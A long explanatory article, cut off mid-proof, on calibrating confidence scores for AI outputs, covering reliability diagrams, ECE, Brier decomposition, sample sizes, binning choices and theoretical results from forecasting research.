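# Calibrated confidence scores for AI outputs: what it takes for 80% confidence to be right 80% of the time

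## What a stated confidence of 80% claims

A confidence score is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the probability that an answer is correct. Weather services have published such numbers for decades, psychologists have collected them from volunteers, and developers now attach them to the output of large language models. Scores are calibrated when 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are right, 60% of those scored 0.6 are right, and so on along the scale.

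Calibration matters in practice largely because people use confidence scores to decide which outputs a person still needs to check. Spotify's *Building Confidence* (2024) describes a typical case. The company uses generative AI to read invoices from vendors around the world, in many languages and layouts, and financial-control rules allow it to trust an output only above a set confidence threshold. Suppose such a firm accepts every output scored 0.8 or higher, and most of those scores are very close to 0.8. It would expect about one error in five. If those answers are right only 65% of the time, more than one in three will be wrong, and the firm can't detect this from the scores alone.

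### A claim about a class of answers

Write C for the score and let Y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score is calibrated if, for every value c that it takes,

P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c.

Confidence scores are calibrated if, among answers with score c, the probability of being right is c. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Dawid called a forecaster well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the events to which he assigns a probability of 30% occur in the long run. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the psychological research, used the 80% case to name the two kinds of miscalibration. A person is overconfident if only 70% of the statements given a probability of .8 are true, and underconfident, which is less alarming, if 95% are true.

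The formula compares a score with the proportion of answers that are right, so a single answer can't show whether the score was calibrated. A score of 0.8 is compatible with that answer being right or wrong. Lichtenstein and colleagues illustrated this with two cases. Someone who gives a statement a probability of 0.7 and then learns that it is false has not necessarily made a mistake, but someone who gives 0.7 to 10,000 independent statements, of which 25 prove true, clearly has. A user who catches one confident error, or a buyer who watches one impressive demonstration, has therefore learned very little about calibration.

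Calibration needs only the scores and the outcomes. Dawid argued that it doesn't require each answer to have a true probability for the score to match. To define the true probability of rain on a particular day, one would have to collect all the days identical to it in every relevant respect, and he doubted that forecasters would agree on which days those were. Calibration suits language models well because most of their answers are already right or wrong when the model produces them, and the probability expresses what the reader doesn't yet know.

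The definition can be applied to any collection of answers, and the choice of collection matters a great deal.

### Right overall and wrong in both domains

Suppose a system has given 1,000 answers, each with a score of 80%. Half are answers to arithmetic problems and half are to legal questions.

| Domain | Answers | Score | Right | Accuracy | Score minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 500 | 80% | 475 | 95% | −15 points |
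| Law | 500 | 80% | 325 | 65% | +15 points |
| Together | 1,000 | 80% | 800 | 80% | 0 |

In the bottom row, the system claims 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time, but neither user gets that overall accuracy. The lawyer relies on answers that are wrong 35% of the time when the score implies 20%, and the person with the arithmetic problems spends effort checking answers that hardly need it. The two errors have opposite signs and equal weight, so they cancel in the overall figure.

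They also cancel only at this mix, so calibration depends on the questions people ask as well as on the score. If next month's questions are 800 legal and 200 arithmetic, overall accuracy falls to 71% while the score stays at 80%, even though the model and its competence in each subject are unchanged.

In 1960 Clarke published an experiment, described by Lichtenstein and colleagues, in which five listeners heard one of five words through noise, picked the word they thought they had heard and rated their confidence on a scale of probabilities. They had practised on twelve tests of 75 items, checking their own calibration after each. All five looked well calibrated when their results were averaged over the five words, but they tended to be overconfident about the words that were hard to make out and underconfident about the easy ones.

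Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, looked for the same pattern in language models without deciding beforehand where it might be. Their method learns to place questions near each other when the model's confidence errors on them are similar, then averages those errors over each neighbourhood. They first tested it on 10,000 artificial data points in three clusters, with scores too high in one, too low in another and correct in the third. A plot of accuracy against confidence for all the points together looked nearly perfect, but the method, which had no information about the clusters, produced a map of the errors that correlated at 0.95 with the true one. This test shows only that the method can find such a pattern when one exists. Across four real benchmarks and twelve language models, some models were off by much the same amount throughout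 a benchmark, while others had distinct regions of overconfidence and underconfidence.

Calibration can also differ between groups when their errors don't cancel out. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) compared calibration across more than 100 languages. For LLaMA3, an older open model from Meta, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 4.6% in English and 23.1% in other languages. Someone who tested that model in English before deploying it in Swahili would have good evidence only about its calibration in English.

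Multicalibration requires a score to be calibrated within every group on a given list, as well as overall. The groups may overlap. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) gives medicine as an example. If medical questions are on the list, a user can expect the scores to be trustworthy on average across medical questions. The guarantee is still an average, though over a smaller class of questions, and it covers only the listed groups.

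Arithmetic and law are obvious domains to separate, but law can be split further into tax law and family law, and tax law can be split by country. At the limit, each group holds one answer, whose accuracy is either 0% or 100%, and calibration becomes meaningless. Long before that point, the groups hold too few known outcomes to measure anything. A group must also be one that somebody could pick out before learning the outcomes, a condition that Dawid built into his analysis. Otherwise, one could select only the wrong answers and find an accuracy of zero at every score. Within those limits, choosing domains is a practical judgment about where errors are likely to differ and where the difference would matter.

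### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, which is different from calibration. A system that is right 95% of the time but claims 99% confidence is more accurate than one that is right 55% of the time and claims 55%, but only the second is calibrated.

Discrimination, the ability of a score to rank right answers above wrong ones, is less familiar than calibration but just as important in use. If a system is right 74% of the time and attaches 74% to every answer, its score is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless for deciding what to check, because right and wrong answers get the same score. A firm that sets its threshold at 70% would accept every answer, including the errors, and raising the threshold to 80% would send every answer to a human. The usual measure of discrimination, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer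 has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A constant score has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as random numbers.

Dawid remarked that a forecaster who quotes the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated, and that calibration is therefore at best a minimal requirement. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, had already compared such a forecaster with a real one, using an example in which it rained on three of ten occasions. His scoring formula runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible. A constant forecast of 0.3 scores 0.42, while the actual forecasts, which varied from one occasion to the next, scored 0.19.

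Conversely, a system that gives 0.90 to every right answer and 0.85 to every wrong one has perfect discrimination but poor calibration. This is a much better defect to have, because someone can relabel the scores once they have checked enough answers to see how often each score is right. Relabelling doesn't help the constant score, because right and wrong answers all get the same number.

### Where the number comes from

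None of this depends on how a system arrives at its score, and there are four common ways.

- **Token probability.** A language model produces text piece by piece and assigns a probability to each piece, called a token. A developer with access to those probabilities can read a score from them, although they measure how likely the wording was, and a model can spread its probability over several wordings of the same correct answer.
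- **Stated confidence.** The user asks the model how sure it is, and the model writes a number or a phrase such as "fairly certain". This works with any model that can hold a conversation.
- **Agreement among repeated answers.** The developer puts the same question to the model several times and counts how often it reaches the same answer. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) gives the intuition, that a confident model should be stable across repetitions, together with the catch that a model can be consistently wrong.
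- **A separate estimator.** Somebody trains a second, usually much smaller, model on past answers marked right or wrong, and uses it to predict whether a new answer is right. It may look at the question and answer, or at the first model's internal activations.

The boundaries between these sources of confidence are loose. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026), for instance, separates asking a model to judge its own correctness from asking it to express confidence. The sources can also be combined. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a score that averages the possible confidence digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, so a model that splits its probability between 7 and 9 gets a score between the two.

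The source of a confidence score can matter a lot for the same model on the same questions. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites measurements on small models, with three to nine billion parameters, in which over 90% of stated confidences were near the maximum whether the answer was right or wrong. Simple estimators trained on the models' internal activations reached an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on the same items. That is moderate discrimination at best, but it means the activations contained some information about the models' errors that the stated confidences did not reflect.

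### Where the idea comes from

In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, proposed that forecasters give a number with every weather prediction to show how certain they were. He used a scale of weights with verbal labels and reported how often the predictions at each weight came true.

Brier, at the US Weather Bureau, worried that forecasters would announce something other than what they believed, because doing so could improve their scores under many of the scoring schemes then in use. His penalty, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, removes that incentive. A forecaster who forecasts only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them gets a worse score, and one with no skill does best by forecasting the usual frequency of rain.

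Psychologists then tested people in general, who mostly did poorly. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave subjects 500 questions with two possible answers, such as which of two cities has more people, and asked for the probability that each chosen answer was correct. The twelve untrained subjects claimed an average probability of 74.1% but were right 68.4% of the time. They said they were completely certain of 22.4% of their answers, and 85% of those were right. Eight researchers who had studied overconfidence, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, overcorrected, claiming an average of 68.2% when they were right 75% of the time.

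The groups were small, but the study also reproduced an earlier finding, now known as the hard-easy effect. People are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, because their confidence changes less than their accuracy does. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimated that their untrained subjects would have appeared roughly calibrated on a test where they got 78% of the answers correct. They concluded that one group might appear better calibrated than another only because the difficulty of its test happened to suit it. This is the pooling problem again, with difficulty in place of subject matter.

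### What has to surround the score

In these early studies, somebody checked the rain gauge the day after the weather forecast. An AI system that answers legal questions has no equivalent check unless its operator builds one. *Position* (2026), a paper on training language models for self-consistency, notes that a model cannot compute for itself whether its answer was correct, and that the judgment requires an outside source of truth. The operator therefore first needs a way to verify answers, using a test suite, a database, another model or a person.

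Each verdict then has to go into an outcome record, along with the answer and its score at the time, so that the proportion of correct answers at each score can be calculated. The record has to keep domains separate, for the reason shown by the 1,000 answers above. When a person corrects an answer, the correction should go into the record and inform later scores, since it is often the only verdict that answer will ever receive.

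Several kinds of evidence bear on whether such an arrangement can work. Mathematical proofs establish what a method can guarantee if their assumptions hold. Benchmark tests measure how far current models' confidence scores are from their actual accuracy on questions with known answers, though a firm's own questions may be different. Laboratory and training experiments examine where a model's confidence comes from and whether training can improve it. Recalibration experiments test how well past outcomes can be used to correct future scores. Only long outcome records can show whether calibration lasts, and weather forecasting and medicine have far more of these than AI does. Studies of human reviewers examine the people whose corrections the arrangement relies on.

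## Checking stated confidence against observed accuracy

All of this evidence depends on comparing scores with outcomes, and the basic arithmetic can be done by hand. Suppose a firm's model gives only three possible confidence scores, and the firm checks a random sample of 1,000 answers from a month of the model's output.

| Score | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Score minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
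| 0.9 | 500 | 400 | 80% | +10 points |
| 0.7 | 300 | 210 | 70% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 130 | 65% | −15 points |
| All (mean 0.76) | 1,000 | 740 | 74% | +2 points |

A reliability diagram plots these accuracies on the vertical axis against the confidence scores on the horizontal axis. If the scores are perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal. Here the point for 0.9 is ten percentage points below the diagonal, which means that score is overconfident. The point for 0.7 is on the diagonal, and the point for 0.5 is fifteen percentage points above it. A line through the three points is much flatter than the diagonal because accuracy rises only from 65% to 80% as the scores rise from 50% to 90%.

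If the firm uses every answer scored 0.9 without review, it will get twice as many errors as it expects. It also spends too much effort on the answers scored 0.5, which are right more than half the time. A good diagram includes the number of answers behind each point, since otherwise a point based on 12 answers looks the same as one based on 500.

### Summary numbers

The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average distance between the points and the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

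ECE = Σ (n_k / N) × |c_k − a_k|

Here n_k is the number of answers in group k, N is the total number of answers, c_k is the group's mean score and a_k is its accuracy. For the firm's data, this gives 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.08. The average gap between a group's mean score and its accuracy, weighted by group size, is therefore 8 percentage points.

The signed gap is mean confidence minus accuracy, 0.76 − 0.74 = +0.02. Overconfidence at the top of the scale and underconfidence at the bottom mostly cancel, so this number alone would make the model look nearly calibrated. The signed gap is still useful because ECE doesn't show the direction of the errors. An ECE of 0.08 could also come from a model that is 8 points too confident everywhere, which would need a different remedy. When the signed gap and the ECE are the same size, all the errors are in the same direction. Here the ECE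 is four times the signed gap, so the errors go in both directions.

The Brier score looks at each answer separately and needs no groups. In the version now in common use, which is half of Brier's original penalty, an answer scored 0.9 adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it is right and 0.9² = 0.81 if it is wrong. The mean over the 1,000 answers is 0.198, which is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split it into three parts:

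Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

0.198 = 0.0095 − 0.0039 + 0.1924

Reliability is Σ (n_k / N) × (c_k − a_k)². It averages the squares of the gaps used in ECE. Despite the name, a lower value is better. An operator can remove this part of the Brier score by relabelling the confidence scores. If the firm reports 0.80 instead of 0.90, and 0.65 instead of 0.50, reliability on these answers falls to zero and the Brier score falls to 0.1885.

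Resolution is Σ (n_k / N) × (a_k − a)², where a is the overall accuracy, here 74%. It measures how far the groups' accuracies are from that average, and higher is better. If the scores separated right answers from wrong ones completely, resolution would be 0.1924. The firm's scores achieve about 2% of that. Relabelling the scores can't raise resolution, so to improve it the firm would need another source of confidence, such as agreement among repeated answers.

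Uncertainty is a × (1 − a), or 0.74 × 0.26. It depends only on a, the share of answers the model gets right, and is largest when a is 50%. Only a more accurate model or easier questions can reduce it, so Brier scores from different sets of questions aren't directly comparable.

The split also gives a baseline. If the firm ignored the model's scores and attached 74% to every answer, reliability and resolution would both be zero and the Brier score would be 0.1924, which is better than the model's 0.198. The model's scores contain some information about which answers are right, but their miscalibration raises the Brier score more than that information lowers it.

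Log loss replaces the squared difference with the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. The firm's scores have an average log loss of 0.594, which is worse than the 0.573 for a constant 74%, and the Brier score ranks them the same way. The two measures differ most on confident errors. A wrong answer has a log loss of 2.3 at a score of 0.9, 4.6 at 0.99 and infinity at 1.0, while the Brier penalty never exceeds 1. A single wrong answer scored at 100% therefore makes a model's average log loss infinite, unless the evaluator caps the scores. Both measures are proper scoring rules, so reporting one's true probability gives the best expected result.

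AUROC for the same data is 0.586 (right answers score higher than wrong ones in 41% of pairs and tie in 35%), only a little better than the 0.5 a constant score would get. Relabelling keeps the scores in the same order, so it wouldn't change the AUROC.

### How many outcomes a check needs

Observed accuracy is an estimate from a sample, with a 95% margin of error of roughly ±1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n), where a is the observed accuracy and n is the sample size. At 80% accuracy, the margins are as follows.

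| Answers with known outcomes | 95% margin | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 8 points | 72% to 88% |
| 400 | about 4 points | 76% to 84% |
| 1,540 | about 2 points | 78% to 82% |

If a firm checks 100 answers and finds 80% correct, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 28%. The firm would probably want to treat systems at the two ends of that range very differently. Halving the margin takes four times as many answers.

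In the firm's data, the accuracies at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 confidence have margins of error of 3.5, 5.2 and 6.6 points. The overconfidence at 0.9 and the underconfidence at 0.5 are therefore much larger than chance would explain. The overall signed gap of 2 points has a margin of about 2.8, so it could easily be zero even though two of the groups are clearly miscalibrated.

Each group needs its own sample. A firm that wants a margin of error of about 4 percentage points at three score levels in each of five domains needs around 400 outcomes for each of the 15 combinations, or 6,000 in total. In practice it needs more, because answers aren't spread evenly across the scores, and the common combinations will pass 400 outcomes well before the rarest ones reach it.

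The formula is unreliable near 100%, where many models' scores are concentrated. If 100 answers scored 0.99 all turn out right, the observed error rate is zero, so the formula gives a margin of zero. But a system with a true error rate of 3% would also get all 100 right about one time in twenty. Distinguishing 99% accuracy from 97% takes many hundreds of answers scored 0.99.

The margins are also valid only if the answers are independent and the sample resembles the output the firm cares about. A hundred answers about the same three contracts contain less information than a hundred about different contracts, because a single misreading can cause several errors. A sample of only the answers that users complained about will have far too many errors. The margins also don't include errors in the verdicts themselves, which a larger sample doesn't remove.

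### The error a perfect score would show

Suppose a perfectly calibrated system gives 100 answers a score of 0.8. It will get exactly 80 of them right only about one time in ten. Usually it will get a nearby number right, such as 77 or 84. ECE takes the absolute value of the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, so a shortfall in one group can't offset a surplus in another. The measured ECE of a perfectly calibrated system is therefore almost always above zero.

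*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) studied this using simulations in which the true error was known, modelled on four neural-network designs and three data sets. The usual estimate of ECE was biased, and the bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. As a system's calibration improves, a larger share of its measured error is therefore noise. The bias could also lead someone to choose the wrong recalibration method.

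An evaluator can find out how much error to expect from chance alone by simulating it:

1. Keep all the scores exactly as they are.
2. For each answer, draw a random number between 0 and 1, and count the answer as right if the number is below its score. This creates outcomes for which the scores are perfectly calibrated.
3. Compute ECE from these invented outcomes.
4. Repeat a few hundred times and take the value that only 5% of the runs exceed.

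That value is the chance floor. For the firm's 1,000 answers, chance alone produces an ECE of about 0.017 on average, and the floor is about 0.03, far below the observed 0.08. If the firm had checked only 100 answers, with the same proportions and results, the ECE would still be 0.08 but the floor would be about 0.10, so the firm would have no good evidence of miscalibration.

Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, ran 300 such simulations for each of four groups of answers from Laya, a model that reads a text such as a support ticket and gives a probability to each option on a list. The floor was 0.195 for a group of 25 answers, 0.138 for 89 and 0.052 for 681. The group of 25 had an ECE of 0.154, which is below its floor, so the ECE doesn't show that the model was underconfident there, even though mean confidence was 84% and accuracy was 96%. A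 group of 270 had a floor of only 0.036, lower than the group of 681, because most of its scores were close to 1, and the accuracy of calibrated answers with such scores varies little by chance. The floor therefore has to be calculated from the actual scores rather than estimated from sample size alone.

Another approach is to subtract the expected effect of chance from the estimate. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, took an estimator of this kind from meteorology and proved that it needs far fewer samples than the ordinary estimate. The number required grows with the square root of the number of distinct scores, rather than in direct proportion to it. In the firm's data, the correction takes about 0.0006 off the reliability term of 0.0095. With a tenth as many answers, it would take off about two-thirds of the term.

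### Choosing the bins

The firm's model gives only three scores, so its answers can be grouped by score. Token probabilities and most separate estimators can produce any number between 0 and 1, so two answers rarely share a score. For these scores, the evaluator has to divide the scale into intervals, called bins, and treat the answers in each bin as one group. Evaluators commonly use ten or fifteen bins of equal width.

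Errors within a bin can cancel, just as errors in two domains can. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues constructed an extreme example in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019). Of 1,000 answers, 450 have a score of 0.52 and are all wrong, while 550 have a score of 0.58 and are all right. With ten equal-width bins, all the answers fall in the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, where the mean score is 0.553 and accuracy is 55%, so the ECE is 0.003. Splitting that bin at 0.55 raises the ECE to 0.465.

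Kumar and colleagues proved that, apart from sampling noise, binning can lower the measured error but not raise it. They also showed that for any set of bins, there is a case where the binned error is zero but the true error is at least 0.49. Choosing better bins can't rule this out if the score takes a continuous range of values. Scaling methods have this problem because they recalibrate a model by passing its raw scores through a smooth curve, which makes the scores continuous.

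Kumar and colleagues tested this on an image classifier that was right 64.3% of the time on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They recalibrated it with a scaling method on 20,000 images, used 5,000 more to place the bins and measured the error on another 25,000. With 15 bins, as in earlier work, the calibration error appeared to be about 0.02, but with more bins it was at least twice that. Their measure averages squared gaps and takes the square root, but they found the same with ECE. Using more bins requires a large sample like theirs, because each bin holds fewer answers and chance has more effect.

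A score with a limited set of values avoids the problem, because each value can have its own group. Stated confidence often has this advantage, because a model that answers in whole percentages can give at most 101 different scores and usually uses far fewer.

The choice of measure can also decide which method comes out best. Nixon and colleagues compared eight ways of recalibrating one image classifier, using 32 measures of calibration built from five either-or choices, such as whether bins have equal widths or equal numbers of answers, and whether gaps are absolute or squared. Six of the eight methods came first on at least one measure. Temperature scaling, a popular method that adjusts a single number, came first under standard ECE but fifth when they changed only the bins, from equal-width to equal-count.

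The same study varied the number of bins from 10 to 50 and checked whether the ranking of the methods stayed the same. The average rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.59 for equal-count bins and 0.37 for equal-width bins. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* also found an advantage for equal-count bins, which gave more accurate estimates of the true error.

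These results come from image classifiers, and the differences between recalibrated versions of one classifier can be very small. Larger differences are less sensitive to the choice of bins. Khan and Misri recomputed their results with 5, 10, 15 and 20 equal-width bins and with 10 equal-count bins. The error of the original scores ranged from 0.133 to 0.156, but it was higher than the error of two recalibrated versions under every rule, and the order of those two never changed. An evaluator can run the same check in minutes, and a conclusion that depends on the number of bins is unreliable.

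Błasiok and Nakkiran's smooth ECE measures calibration error without bins. It compares confidence and accuracy around each score, giving nearby scores the most weight, so no answer falls just to one side of a boundary. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, computed it alongside ordinary ECE for five sources of confidence across nine language models. On average, the sources ranked in the same order under both measures, but the values were quite different. For stated confidence, the average was 0.384 with bins and 0.291 without, and for one model the smooth value was only half the binned one. It would therefore be a mistake to compare a smooth ECE from one study with a binned ECE from another.

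### Comparing models that differ in accuracy

Suppose two models assign 100% confidence to every answer, and one is right 90% of the time and the other 70%. Their ECEs are 0.10 and 0.30. The first appears much better calibrated, although neither model's confidence indicates which answers are wrong. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons have this problem, including claims that larger models, or models that reason at length before answering, are better calibrated.

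They tested eight pairs of open models on five sets of questions. Three pairs contrasted a small model with a large one from the same family, and five contrasted more reasoning with less in the same model. Across the 40 combinations, differences in accuracy and differences in ECE had a correlation of −0.67, so the more accurate model usually had the lower ECE. Yang and colleagues then repeated the comparisons with accuracy held equal, in three ways:

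- They kept only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, which typically left 78% of them.
- They kept all the questions but reweighted one model's right and wrong answers until its accuracy matched the other's.
- They had both models score the same pool of answers, including each other's.

Across three sources of confidence, there were 120 comparisons. The model with the lower ordinary ECE stayed ahead under all three methods in only 28% of them. This figure slightly understates how well the original rankings held up, since each had three chances to fail, and the third method tests something rather different by having models judge answers they didn't write. In 30% of comparisons, the first two methods both reversed the original ranking. Reversals were much less common when the two models' accuracies were within 10 points of each other. Some question sets were small, one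 with just 198 questions, but the reversals mostly held up when Yang and colleagues resampled the data.

The reweighted figure is the recommended default, but it has an important weakness. Suppose a model scores every answer 0.8 and is right 80% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. To compare it with a model that is right 60% of the time, the method counts each right answer as 0.75 of an answer and each wrong one as two. Weighted accuracy falls to 60% while the scores stay at 0.8, which gives the model an ECE of 0.20. A calibrated model would have lowered its scores on questions hard enough to reduce its accuracy to 60%, but the reweighting can't account for that. The method that keeps only questions on which the models had the same outcome has a related problem. Dawid's definition of calibration requires the questions to be selected before the answers are known, and nobody could select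 these questions that way.

The right comparison depends on the purpose. A firm deciding whether to rely on a model's scores needs the ordinary figures on its own questions, because its users will see errors at the rate they actually occur. A researcher who claims that reasoning makes a model better at recognising its own mistakes needs to show that the improvement doesn't come only from making fewer mistakes. Controlling for accuracy helps, as does reporting AUROC, which doesn't improve merely because a larger share of the answers is right.

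### When the wording changes

All the checks so far rely on each answer having one score. Xia and colleagues tested whether a model gives the same answer the same score when the instructions change. They did not reword the questions, since that might have changed their meaning. They asked for stated confidence in seven ways. Some changed the scale from 0–1 to 0–100% or 0–10, some replaced "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty", and two offered a list of phrases running from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost Certain", which the researchers converted to numbers. They tested the other sources of confidence with ten versions of the instruction to answer, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer for the question". The test covered nine models from 2024 and early 2025, with 1,000 questions from each of four collections.

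The researchers measured the standard deviation of an answer's scores across the different wordings, averaged over all answers. For stated confidence, it was about 0.10, ranging from 0.05 for the steadiest model to 0.25 for the smallest model. Completely random scores would have given 0.27. In one case, GPT-4o's confidence in the same answer to a trivia question ranged from 0.05 to 0.95, depending on how the researchers asked. The standard deviation was 0.08 for token probabilities and only 0.01 for a separately trained estimator.

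Some of the variation in stated confidence probably comes from the change of scale and from converting phrases to numbers, and few firms would mix all seven versions in one product. When the researchers changed only the instruction to answer and asked for confidence in the same way each time, the variation fell to 0.03. Still, firms edit their prompts, often for reasons unrelated to confidence. Calibration depends on the prompt as well as the model, so an edit to the part that asks for confidence is a good reason to check it again. Averages can also hide this instability, because two wordings could both give calibrated scores over thousands of answers and still lead a firm to pick different answers for human review.

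Steadiness alone isn't enough, because a score that never changes is perfectly steady. Xia and colleagues simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers to each. The score depended only on the question's difficulty, so right and wrong answers to the same question scored the same. The ECE was 0.01 and the AUROC was 0.83, which both look excellent. Such a score helps in deciding which questions to send to a person, but it can't help anyone choose between two answers to the same question.

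The researchers therefore also measured how much more a score differs between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. The result for stated confidence was 0.065, below the 0.091 for random scores. The models tended to state much the same confidence regardless of the answer. Asking the model whether its answer was true and using the probability it gave to "True" produced a better result, 0.229, although that score varied more under rewording than the trained estimator's.

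### What a calibration report should state

A vendor's claim that its scores are "well calibrated" or have an ECE of 0.03 leaves out most of what a buyer needs to judge it. The figures below are the minimum a buyer needs, with values from the firm's 1,000 answers.

| Item | The firm's result |
|---|---|
| Sample | 1,000 answers, drawn at random from one month of output |
| Domains | Not recorded |
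| Accuracy at each score, with 95% interval | 0.9: 80% ± 3.5 points; 0.7: 70% ± 5.2; 0.5: 65% ± 6.6 |
| ECE and chance floor | 0.08, against a floor of about 0.03 |
| Signed gap | +2 points ± 2.8 |
| Discrimination | AUROC 0.586 |

The report should also give the model version, the exact wording of the prompt, any binning rule, and how the firm decided which answers were right. With those details, someone else can repeat the check the same way after an update and compare the results.

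The most serious gap in this example is the lack of information about domains. If the answers scored 0.9 are right 80% of the time in every subject, the firm can relabel 0.9 as 0.8. But if they are the same mix of arithmetic and law as in the earlier example, the new label would still be 15 points too high for the legal answers.

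## What can be proved about calibration

The checks described so far work on answers that somebody has already marked right or wrong. A proof can also cover answers nobody has seen yet, as long as its assumptions hold for them. Some of the best-known proofs about calibration guarantee less than they appear to, usually because of their assumptions.

### Why honesty gets the best score

Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and a forecaster reports q. The Brier loss is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, so the expected loss is

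p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The report q does not affect the term p(1 − p). The other term, (q − p)², is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the forecaster minimizes expected loss by reporting p. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule.

Some formulas that look just as reasonable lack this property. The table shows the expected loss for an answer with an 80% chance of being right, under the Brier score and under the absolute difference between the reported confidence and the outcome.

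| Report | Expected Brier loss | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A forecaster penalized by the distance between the reported confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong) does best by claiming certainty. Squaring the distance removes this incentive because it penalizes large errors much more heavily than small ones. Raising the report from 0.9 to 1.0 then reduces the penalty by 0.01 if the answer is right but increases it by 0.19 if the answer is wrong.

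The proof assumes that the forecaster cares only about the expected score, and it doesn't show that the forecaster knows p. A forecaster who believes that a legal answer has a 95% chance of being right will report 0.95, even if such answers are right only 65% of the time. That report raises the expected penalty by 0.3² = 0.09 compared with the correct one, but the forecaster can't tell. A proper scoring rule removes the reason to misreport a belief and, over many answers, gives the forecaster a reason to improve it, but it doesn't supply the knowledge needed to do so.

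Another problem arises when the same system chooses both the answer and its confidence score. If an answer has probability p of being right, its lowest possible expected Brier loss is p(1 − p). This is zero for an answer that is certain to be wrong, so a model trained on the Brier score alone could minimize its loss by giving absurd answers with 0% confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains models with a reward for correctness minus the Brier loss. If a right answer earns one point, a model that reports its confidence as p has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p) = p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

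### Calibration without knowledge

Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster, one whose beliefs obey the laws of probability, must expect to be calibrated. The forecaster gives a probability of rain each day, learns what happened and uses it in the next forecast. An evaluator selects some of the days, such as all those with a forecast near 30%, using only information available before each day's weather. The forecaster must be certain that, in the long run, the share of rainy days in the selection will match the average forecast on those days. This is because, given what the forecaster knew, the expected difference between outcome and forecast was zero each day, so the average difference shrinks towards zero as the days accumulate.

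This certainty exists only in the forecaster's own beliefs. In a comment on the paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane described someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person's beliefs are coherent but will soon prove wrong. Kadane also thought no human could meet the assumptions, because the forecaster would have to decide in advance how to respond to every possible discovery and never forget anything relevant.

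Dawid himself found the result troubling. Suppose that each day a forecaster names a temperature they give the maximum a 50% chance of exceeding, and over many days the maximum exceeds it 80% of the time. Most people would conclude that the forecasts were too low. A coherent forecaster has to dismiss this evidence, because their original beliefs already accounted for everything that might happen. Dawid argued that people should treat their own probabilities as tentatively as those from a statistical system for medical diagnosis, and change them when they conflict with the record. On this view, recalibration is good practice even though a perfectly coherent forecaster would never do it.

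He doubted that a coherent forecaster could be calibrated whatever happened, but didn't rule it out. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved in a single page that none can be, with an example in which the weather depends on the forecast. After a forecast of 50% or less, the chance of rain is 50 points higher than the forecast. After any higher forecast, it is at most 50%, so the forecast never matches the chance of rain.

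*A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) states the argument for any deterministic algorithm, one that always computes the same forecast from the same past outcomes. An opponent who can run the algorithm makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeps the day dry otherwise. Every forecast then misses by at least 50 points. This shows that nobody can guarantee a deterministic forecaster's calibration without assuming something about the events. Such forecasters can still be well calibrated in practice, because real weather doesn't respond to forecasts.

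In 1998, Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who uses some randomness can become calibrated against every opponent. The opponent may know the forecaster's method and the whole history, but has to fix today's weather before the forecaster makes a random choice. If the forecaster picks at random between 49% and 51%, for example, the opponent can't tell which side of 50% the forecast will fall on. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, recalls that Foster and Vohra had a technical report by 1991 but took seven more years to publish it, partly because many editors rejected the result as impossible.

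Hart's own proof treats forecasting as a game:

1. Suppose the forecaster knew the opponent's strategy, including any randomness in it. The forecaster could work out the probability of rain each day and announce it, rounded to one of N allowed values.
2. Over enough days, these forecasts would be close to calibrated, by the law of large numbers.
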